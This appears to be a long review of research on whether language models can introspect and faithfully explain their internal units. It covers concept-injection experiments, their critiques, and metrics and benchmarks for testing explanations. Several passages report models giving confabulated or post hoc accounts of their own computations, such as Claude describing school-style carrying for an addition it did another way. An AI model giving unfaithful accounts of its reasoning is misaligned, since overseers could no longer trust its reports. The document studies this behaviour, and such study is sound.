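Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task. The reports become unreliable when researchers ask later about causes that people never attended to. By analogy, a model might be able to report that a unit for snow is active even if it cannot report what activated the unit or what the unit will change.

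### Conditions for a genuine report

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to that state. They accept as a minimal case a model that correctly works out its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

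*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) discusses an objection from Song and colleagues. A unit can cause a model's report about it even when the model is only reading its own transcript, from which anyone else could draw the same conclusion. Suppose an active snow unit leads a model to write three sentences about skiing, and the model then reports that it is thinking about snow. The unit caused the report through those sentences, but a reader could have inferred the same thing from them. Song and colleagues therefore require the report to come from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

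Lindsey sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report is true of the internal state.
- Grounding: a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the state influences the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it.

A model fails the last criterion if it begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because researchers have stimulated neurons that make the word likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this criterion.

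### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, concept injection, activates a known direction and checks whether the model reports it. To get a vector for bread, he ran the model on "Tell me about bread", took the activation just before the reply at one layer, and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added this vector, v, to the residual stream at the same layer with strength α:

new h = h + α · v

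The vector is a single direction, so adding it amounts to steering one unit. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The word "bread" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a steered model could pass by writing "bread" and then inferring from its own output that something was wrong.

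At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Other Claude models did worse, and the more capable of them weren't consistently better. None of the models in public use claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Some variants trained to avoid refusing requests often made this false claim, and models that had only been through their initial training on text couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

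For Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. After injection at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after writing the word. Lindsey found that at lower strengths the model usually denied detecting a thought. At high strengths the concept dominated the reply, and a model injected with "dust" claimed there was a faint speck of dust.

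Random directions were harder to detect than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. It therefore doesn't respond equally to every disturbance of its activations.

Lindsey also checked whether injection just makes the model more likely to say yes. Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often after injection when asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no". In another version of the experiment, the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it. It still detected 18 per cent of the injections.

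However, the explanation in the prompt helps a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the concept. Even in successful trials, he counts only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. A remark that the thought felt "overly intense" could be an embellishment.

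### The concept or only a disturbance?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. For the two large models, each figure in the table comes from the layer with the best result and counts only coherent replies.

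| Model | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then confabulate the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

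The correct answers need a different explanation, since no model could guess one of 821 concepts 13.9 per cent of the time by chance. Lederman and Mahowald attribute them to steering. In the original design, the injection continues while the model writes, so it makes the right word more likely even if the model knows nothing about its own state. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injection in the middle and later layers. Wrong answers appeared after about 12 words, while correct answers took about 43 words with injection at layer 35, perhaps because steering needed time to overcome the default guess.

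Another test separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. Before asking about injected thoughts, the researchers replaced the model's previous reply, "Ok", with the concept word, for example "Bread". At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. The largest increase in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. Without an injection, the visible word caused no false alarms.

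The evidence that models can't detect which concept was injected isn't conclusive. For injection at layers 20 to 40, Qwen mentioned the right concept about as often when the injection stopped before the reply as when it continued, so continued steering can't explain those answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues also injected concepts only during an earlier turn of the conversation, and the model's stored results for that turn retained information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them as its own state.

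Even the detection rates partly reflect suggestibility. With an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, but at many other layers it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself.

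The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document about introspection in language models to the prompt, which raised Qwen-32B's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, according to Macar and colleagues. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-70B, where accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

### What the detection responds to

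Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma that detect an injected vector. They used transcoders, which are like SAEs but approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Some features in late layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are active by default. An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so the model can answer "Yes".

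They confirmed this by changing the gates' activations. Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in 39.5 per cent of trials that contained one. Returning the top gates to their normal activations lowered this to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activations from a run with an injection into a run without one, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials.

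The circuit helps explain how a model could detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Some evidence carriers are specific, such as those for geological terms, which respond to an injection of "granite". But hundreds of thousands of carriers feed into the same gates, and a suppressed gate doesn't indicate which carriers suppressed it. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers. When Macar and colleagues made the reply begin "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and restored the gates, the model still named the concept correctly 46.2 per cent of the time, down from 57.7 per cent.

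Training also affects whether a model reports what it detects. The circuit develops after the initial training on text, when models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models also learn to deny having thoughts, and removing the direction responsible for refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to every run. On 100 new concepts, this raised detection by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 55, with no false alarms. Low detection rates in ordinary use therefore underestimate what a model can report, and its difficulty naming concepts may be partly fixable.

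In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere. They read the model's answer from its scores for the first output token instead of from a free-form reply, so the model could not draw on text it had already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" without an injection |
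|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% |

These are favourable cases, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary test. The models scored below 10 per cent on random directions of the same length, so the direction must be meaningful to the model, even though the task doesn't require the model to name it.

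Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads. One group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to another position, the model usually reported that one instead. Macar and colleagues had found that attention mattered little in their task, so a network may use different parts to answer different questions about an injection.

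### An unusual state or an injected one?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model can detect an injection without representing its own state. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually large. In Lindsey's design, the state is unusual in exactly the trials that contain an injection, so success can't show whether the model detects the injection or just the unusual state.

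They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often called these trials injections. When the models could also choose a third answer, manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

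This is a strong objection to saying that the models know about interventions on their activations, but it matters less for explaining units. A model that has read that it is obsessed with bread probably has a bread direction active. A report that it is thinking about bread would then be true, even if the model was wrong about where the thought came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect what a state contains but not its source. The mistaken reports of apples are a bigger problem, because a report that names the wrong concept is useless as a description of the unit.

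Even a perfect report would name only the topic of an active unit, not its other triggers or its effects.

### Learning to report and control a direction

In neurofeedback, people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They chose a direction d in the model's activations and calculated how far the activation h for each of many sentences lay along it:

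a = h · d

The researchers labelled each sentence by whether the model's activation along a chosen direction was high or low. They then put several labelled sentences into a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. Some directions came from a classifier trained to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In a second task, the model had to raise or lower its activation along the chosen direction.

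The models did better with more examples, and with directions that had a clear meaning or accounted for much of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that a model can monitor only a small part of its activation space. If so, it could not monitor most randomly chosen units.

Singh and colleagues question whether the models monitored anything. A model that sees examples labelled high for cruelty and low for kindness can learn to label new sentences by their content, as a reader could. They tested this by training the classifier on shuffled labels, which gave a well-defined direction with no clear meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B then fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. For the principal components, simple classifiers that saw only the words' embeddings matched or beat the model.

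These controls remove the positive evidence that the model used its activations, since the text alone can explain its success. They don't prove that the model ignored its activations, because learning an arbitrary direction from a prompt is a harder task, and a model might fail at it despite having some access to its own state.

The same difficulty affects any test that uses ordinary text. The text and the network's weights determine a unit's activation, so in principle an outsider could always calculate it. Concept injection avoids this by activating a direction that the text gives no reason to expect.

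The evidence that models can control their activations has a similar weakness. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though even that instruction raised it above its usual level. All the models he tested showed this effect, regardless of capability. Lindsey suspects that the effect relies on the mechanism models use when preparing to talk about a subject, which wouldn't require a model to observe its own state.

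### Which representations a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied which of its internal representations Claude can report. They call the reportable set a global workspace, after a theory of the brain in which a small part of its activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic.

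*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The representations the lens finds make up the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, locates the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

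*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)* also reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The paper found that most of what a language model does, including fluent writing, simple recall and correct grammar, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

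Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares models with people, who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the processes that control their posture. If the comparison holds, a model should be unable to report on many of its own units. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for making verbs agree with their subjects are probably among them. A model could explain the rule of agreement, but it would take the explanation from what it knows about grammar.

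Researchers may still explain a unit outside the J-space by inserting its direction in place of a word or training an explainer on it, since neither method requires the model to detect the unit in normal operation. The lens also averages over contexts, so it could miss some units. If a unit made a word more likely in half of its contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect would be zero.

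### Reporting a state and explaining a process

In one of Lindsey's experiments, a model gave a report that depended on its activations, but also gave a false account of how they arose. He asked Claude what word a sentence brought to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Claude normally said the answer was an accident when he asked whether it had meant to say it. When he injected the vector for bread into its activations on the earlier sentence, Claude more often said that it had meant to.

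The change depended on the content and timing of the injection. Injecting a control vector for a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, didn't have the same effect. Claude's claim of intention therefore depended on what had been active before the answer. But Claude also made up a reason for thinking of bread, when the real reason was the injection.

Arithmetic provides an example that involves no injection. In the circuit-tracing project that produced the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

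This closely matches what Nisbett and Wilson described. Nearly anyone would guess that someone adding two numbers had carried the 1, and the model's training data contained many descriptions of that method. The model learned to add and to explain addition from different examples, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its calculation. However, the question was about a whole calculation rather than a single active feature.

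*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compared more broadly models' explanations of their answers with what researchers could find inside the models. The first task required two steps, such as finding the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model answered and then explained its answer, and a second model extracted the intermediate step, here Ingmar Bergman, from the explanation. An explanation counted as faithful if Patchscopes could decode that step from the relevant activations.

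| Model | Faithful explanations, correct answers | Faithful explanations, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 32.6% |

So even when the answer was right, about a third to a half of the explanations named a step the researchers couldn't find. Some models may have reached the answer by a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. Patchscopes could also have missed some names, since it often gives wrong answers, as Millicent Li's team showed. And finding a name in an activation doesn't prove the model used it.

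Their second task, sorting news articles and legal clauses into categories, is more relevant to units. For each concept that an explanation mentioned, the researchers subtracted that concept's direction from the model's activations and checked whether the probability of the model's answer changed. The score was the share of mentioned concepts that influenced the answer.

For correct answers, Gemma 2 9B scored 96 per cent on news but only 56 per cent on legal clauses. The 27B version scored lower on both, at 74 and 53 per cent, so larger models weren't always more faithful. Because the score covers only the concepts an explanation mentions, an explanation could get 100 per cent even if it left out the direction with the largest effect on the answer, just as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings.

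## Which experiments would separate a faithful account from a post hoc one?

A post hoc account can pass any single test, so researchers need to run several and to write down what each kind of account predicts before they see the results.

A faithful account of the feature that was active on political events but promoted tokens about days, weeks and months would give both facts. A post hoc account might start from a hint of politics and add what usually goes with it, such as elections and voters. Four tests would treat the two accounts differently:

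| Test | If the account is faithful | If the account is post hoc | Rival explanation that a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the unit's activation on new texts, including weak activations | Right across the whole range | Right on the strongest examples, wrong on weak ones and near misses | The account fits only the examples behind it |
| Predict the result of an intervention before running it | Steering adds words about days and weeks | Steering adds words about politics | The account describes the trigger and assumes that the effect is the same |
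| Give the explainer another unit's vector, or a random one | The account changes with the vector | The account stays the same, or is just as confident about a random vector | The prompt or the explainer's habits produced the account |
| Ask about a unit whose role researchers planted | The account gives the planted role | The account gives the role such a unit would usually have | The explainer guessed from general knowledge |

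### Predicting activations on new texts

The new texts should cover the unit's whole range of activations, because a label based on the strongest examples can be wrong about the rest. They should also include near misses, such as an article about office politics, which fits the account loosely but may not activate the unit.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of texts. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 scoring metrics, starting from a correct list of the inputs that contain a unit's concept. In the missing labels test, they deleted about half the entries at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a unit active on all cats. In the extra labels test, they added wrong entries until the list was about twice as long, to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table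 shows how often six of the metrics did so, averaged over units from vision and language models.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of activating inputs that fit the description) | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision (share of fitting inputs that activate the unit) | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy (share of all inputs classified correctly) | 23.8% | 70.4% |
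| Correlation, half top examples and half random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Most of the failures occur because many units are active only rarely. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Its accuracy is 99.9 per cent, almost the same as for a perfect description, because on nearly all the inputs the unit is inactive and the description doesn't apply. F1 doesn't count those inputs, so the description scores 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect one.

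The simulation score uses the mix of top and random examples that failed the extra labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why the labels in the audit by Huang and colleagues scored so much better on simulation than on precision and recall. Only five metrics passed both checks: ordinary correlation, F1, cosine similarity and two others that also handle rare concepts well. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and the checks apply only to descriptions of what triggers a unit.

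A good metric also needs enough data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured score can be from the true one. For accuracy, with n randomly drawn inputs and a list of C candidate labels, all the errors are at most

√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 labels, 50,000 inputs and a δ of 0.05, this comes to about 0.01. For AUROC, the probability that an input with the concept activates the unit more than one without it, the n in the formula is multiplied by ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the concept's frequency. If the concept occurs in one input in a thousand, the bound grows to about 0.33, which is too loose to be of much use. Accuracy therefore has the tightest guarantee, but it is also one of the metrics that failed both sanity checks.

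Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but they mean only that a label matches the unit's activations. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, so it would not have ruled out the labels for BERT's neurons that changed from one collection of text to another.

They also measured stability by repeating the labelling on many resampled sets of images. The table shows how often a neuron's most common label came up in three image classifiers.

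| Labelling method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |

A label that changes when a researcher uses slightly different images is poor evidence about the unit. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a set of labels that covers, for example, 95 of 100 runs. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right label, but the proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and scores higher than the others by a clear margin. A stable label can also be wrong, since an explainer that always gave the label "apple" would be perfectly stable.

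### Testing a label on inputs made to fit it

Researchers can also test an account by creating new inputs from it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined only neurons in image classifiers whose strongest activations stood out clearly from their typical ones. The researchers grouped the image patches that activated each neuron most and gave each group candidate labels. They then used an image generator to make pictures from each label and counted how many activated the neuron more than 99 per cent of ordinary images did. For one neuron, 98 per cent of the pictures made from "curly dense coat" reached that threshold, compared with only 26 per cent of those made from "small round beards", although both labels came from images that strongly activated the neuron.

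Across a layer of ResNet-50, the new method's labels had an average success rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent without the verification step and 57.9 per cent for labels from CLIP-Dissect. But Ji and colleagues discard labels that score below the average and then recalculate the average from the rest. If three labels scored 90, 80 and 30 per cent, their average would be 67 per cent, and dropping the worst would raise it to 85 per cent without improving any label. Testing the remaining labels on new pictures would give a fairer figure.

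The success rate is also a form of precision, which Oikarinen and colleagues found scores narrow descriptions too highly. For example, "black cats" would get a perfect score for a unit that is active on all cats. Ji and colleagues describe their test as an intervention, but it changes the input rather than the unit, so it shows what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron has. In the one example of an effect they report, ablating a neuron that was most active on cats' eyes mainly lowered the classifier's accuracy on cats and related animals.

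### Predicting an intervention before running it

To test an account's claims about a unit's effects, a researcher could give the account to a person or model that knows nothing else about the unit. This reader would predict which words become more or less likely when the unit's activation rises, in which contexts, and which words stay equally likely. A second reader would answer the same questions from an ordinary label describing what activates the unit. The researcher would then raise the unit's activation and check both sets of predictions. To pass, the account would have to lead to more accurate predictions than the label.

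The test can separate a faithful account from a post hoc one only on units whose trigger and effect differ, like the one for political events. An explainer that assumed the effect matched the trigger would have been correct for 41 per cent of the features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared.

This test is also safer than editing a description and steering with the difference, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, because the edited words can themselves produce the expected result. Here the researcher moves only the unit's own direction, so the account can't influence the outcome.

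### Swapping the vector

Suppose the explainer describes 100 units, and 70 of its accounts match their units. That sounds good until one learns that 50 of the accounts also match a different unit chosen at random, which could happen if most of them are vague. The difference of 20 is a better measure of how much the accounts say about particular units. (These figures are invented.)

The most demanding swap replaces a unit with one that has a similar meaning. If an explainer gives the same account of a unit for snow and a unit for ice, it has identified the general subject but not the difference between the units. Random vectors, which should have the same length as the real ones, test whether the explainer invents meanings. The best response to most of them is that they have no clear meaning.

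An explainer could pass all these swap tests and still take the details of its accounts from general knowledge. To detect this, researchers need to test it on units whose roles differ from what general knowledge would suggest.

### Planting the answer

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known rules and asked language models to describe them. Some imitate neurons: a second language model scores how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport, and the describing model has to work out the concept by trying words. Others have a planted exception, such as a function that returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined".

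The best describing model, GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It often started with ordinary words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to spiders. On the imitation neurons, it succeeded 56 per cent of the time when it chose all its own words, and 89 per cent when the researchers gave it some relevant examples to start from. Guessing would have scored about 33 per cent, because the test was to pick the one example of three that fitted the description.

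Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it, then described the function from those outputs. This is clearly a post hoc account. Llama 2's descriptions of the imitation neurons did no better than guessing, and because the researchers had written the rules for those neurons, they could be sure that the descriptions were wrong.

*FIND* also shows how lenient a test of descriptions can be. GPT-4's descriptions of functions that alter strings of letters were good enough to pick out the right example 82 per cent of the time. But when GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the functions, only 23 per cent of its programs gave the right output on all ten test strings. A description can pass the first test and still be too vague to predict exactly what the function does.

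The functions Schwettmann and colleagues used do not feed into later layers, so they can be used to test only descriptions of inputs and outputs. They are also separate from the model that describes them, so the study did not test self-explanation.

Other researchers have planted roles inside transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what every part does. Writing such programs takes work. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 of them and found that GPT-4 Turbo could correctly write only 57 of 101 test programs.

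Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the resulting networks are quite unlike ordinary ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. They therefore trained a set of 86 more realistic transformers to follow known programs. During training, they patched a part of the program and the matching part of the network in the same way, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's.

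Parts of the network with no assigned role could still affect the output, so the researchers also patched those parts and penalised any resulting change in the output. Anyone who plants a role in a unit faces the same problem, because a faithful account of the unit could look wrong if other units performed part of that role.

Gupta and colleagues used their networks to test methods for finding which connections matter. A method that used real interventions did well, and integrated gradients did about as well. A version of attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these networks were very small.

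The *InterpBench* networks can't explain themselves, because each one runs a single small algorithm and can't write sentences. Their planted roles also belong to attention heads and whole blocks of neurons rather than single units. Gupta and colleagues say the collection is unsuitable for testing descriptions in words, and suggest planting roles in smaller parts as future work. A test of self-explanation would need a planted role in a language model that can still answer questions.

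### Rewiring what reads the unit

The change from "snow" to "sand" mentioned earlier is one way to plant such a role. It keeps a unit's direction and triggers but alters what the later layers do with it. The following design is a proposal that no one cited here has tested.

Suppose a unit with direction d is active on snow and promotes words about snow, and another with direction d′ promotes words about sand. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Each later layer reads the residual stream through one or more matrices. For each such matrix W, and for the unembedding matrix at the end, the researcher makes the replacement

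W′ = W + (Wd′ − Wd)dᵀ

Multiplying the new matrix by d gives W′d = Wd + (Wd′ − Wd) = Wd′, so the later layers now respond to the snow direction as they did to the sand direction. For example, let d = (1, 0), d′ = (0, 1) and W = (3, 7). Before the edit, the response to d was 3 and the response to d′ was 7. The edit adds 4 to the first entry of W, so W′ = (7, 7) and both responses are 7.

The layers before the unit don't change, so its activation on any text is the same as before. It still activates on snow, but it now promotes words about sand. The researcher would confirm the new effect by steering, because the edit may not work equally well for every unit.

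The edit could also disturb the network in other ways, so the experiment needs a comparison. A sham edit adds a change of the same size but ties it to a random direction r, at right angles to d:

W + (Wd′ − Wd)rᵀ

This leaves the response to d as it was, so the unit should still promote words about snow.

After rewiring the network, the researcher inserts the unit's vector, d, and asks which words the unit makes more likely. An explainer's answers depend on the vector, the prompt and the explainer's own weights. If all three stay the same, so does the distribution of answers, though single answers vary by chance. The edit therefore can't affect the answers of an outside explainer, however capable, or of a copy of the target trained before the edit and then left unchanged. Only the rewired network has the edit in the weights that produce its answers.

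The small adapters that Pepper and colleagues trained would suit this test because they don't change the network's weights. The researcher could train an adapter on effect descriptions, freeze it, then rewire the network. The direction should enter at the unit's own layer, as in SAEVerbalizer. If it entered earlier, the first layers might alter it before it reached the rewired ones, and a failure would be hard to interpret.

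As an invented example, suppose the rewired network names the new effect for 60 of 100 rewired units and for 10 of 100 units with a sham edit. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. General knowledge, the wording of the prompt and the vector itself could not explain it either, because they are the same in both groups. The result would establish that the answers depend on how the later layers use the unit.

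A correct answer would not show that the network observes its own weights. The word "sand" may appear only because the inserted direction steers the later layers towards sand. The answer would still be faithful as an effect description, since it is true and depends on the effect. For a stricter test, the researcher could plant an effect that steering alone would not describe, such as making the network write in French. A network that was only being steered would answer in French, while one that could describe the effect might say, in English, that the unit leads to French text.

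The researcher should also ask what activates the unit. The right answer is still snow. If the rewired network's answer is sand, it has inferred the trigger from the effect, and its descriptions of what triggers ordinary units may rest on the same inference. An explainer that describes only triggers should give the same answer before and after the edit, and this would not count as a failure.

Success also would not show privileged access in the full sense, because an outside model that received the edited weights or the results of steering might describe the new effect just as well. The 60 per cent figure would apply to large, artificial changes. Units that developed in training may have weaker or more complicated effects, and the network's accounts of those could be worse.

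### Units with several roles or changing effects

A unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. *FIND* includes synthetic neurons of this type, such as one that responds to both winter sports and plants. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as responding to one concept or another, so an account that names only one is too narrow. A fair test would score each concept separately and report how many the account covers.

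Effects can also depend on context. The feature that promotes "war" in business settings would seem to do nothing if researchers steered it only in recipes. Researchers therefore need to predict where an effect should occur, and also test contexts where it should not. Ablating only one of several redundant units can also make a correct account look wrong.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

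An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, so the result may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. Gupta and colleagues saw a sign of this in networks whose mechanisms they had designed. Only the parts they had given a role affected the output when set to their average activation, but some of the others also affected it when set to zero.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a less obvious case in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Patching a direction can have exactly the expected effect even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Consider a network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then computes

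output = 2 × (second activation) + (third activation)

The output always equals x, and it depends only on the third activation. The first activation varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two activations equally. With an input of 3, the activations are (3, 0, 3), and with an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the direction from the second run into the first gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch changes the output by using the variation in the first activation to switch on the second, which is never active otherwise. This makes the direction appear to carry the input's value to the output, though it doesn't in an unpatched run.

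The explanation "this unit carries the value of the input" would pass both a trigger test and an intervention test here. Patching the first two activations separately exposes the error, since neither patch changes the output. Researchers can also check whether the patched state occurs on ordinary inputs. It doesn't in this case, because the second activation is never 1.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since even sensible and desirable explanations could count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. The reply is partly persuasive for networks that spread information over many neurons, where patching one neuron at a time may fail even if the direction is a real part of the computation. The dispute matters more for a direction that researchers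 found by searching for a desired effect on the output than for an SAE feature that was not chosen for its effect. But both kinds of unit need to be tested within their normal range of activation as well as under strong steering.

The rewiring test is also open to this objection. It permanently changes the network, altering what the later layers receive from every activation with some component along d. The sham edit controls for the size of the disturbance but not for every consequence of rewiring that direction. The researcher should therefore check that the rewired network still predicts ordinary text about as well as before, and leave out the units for which it doesn't.
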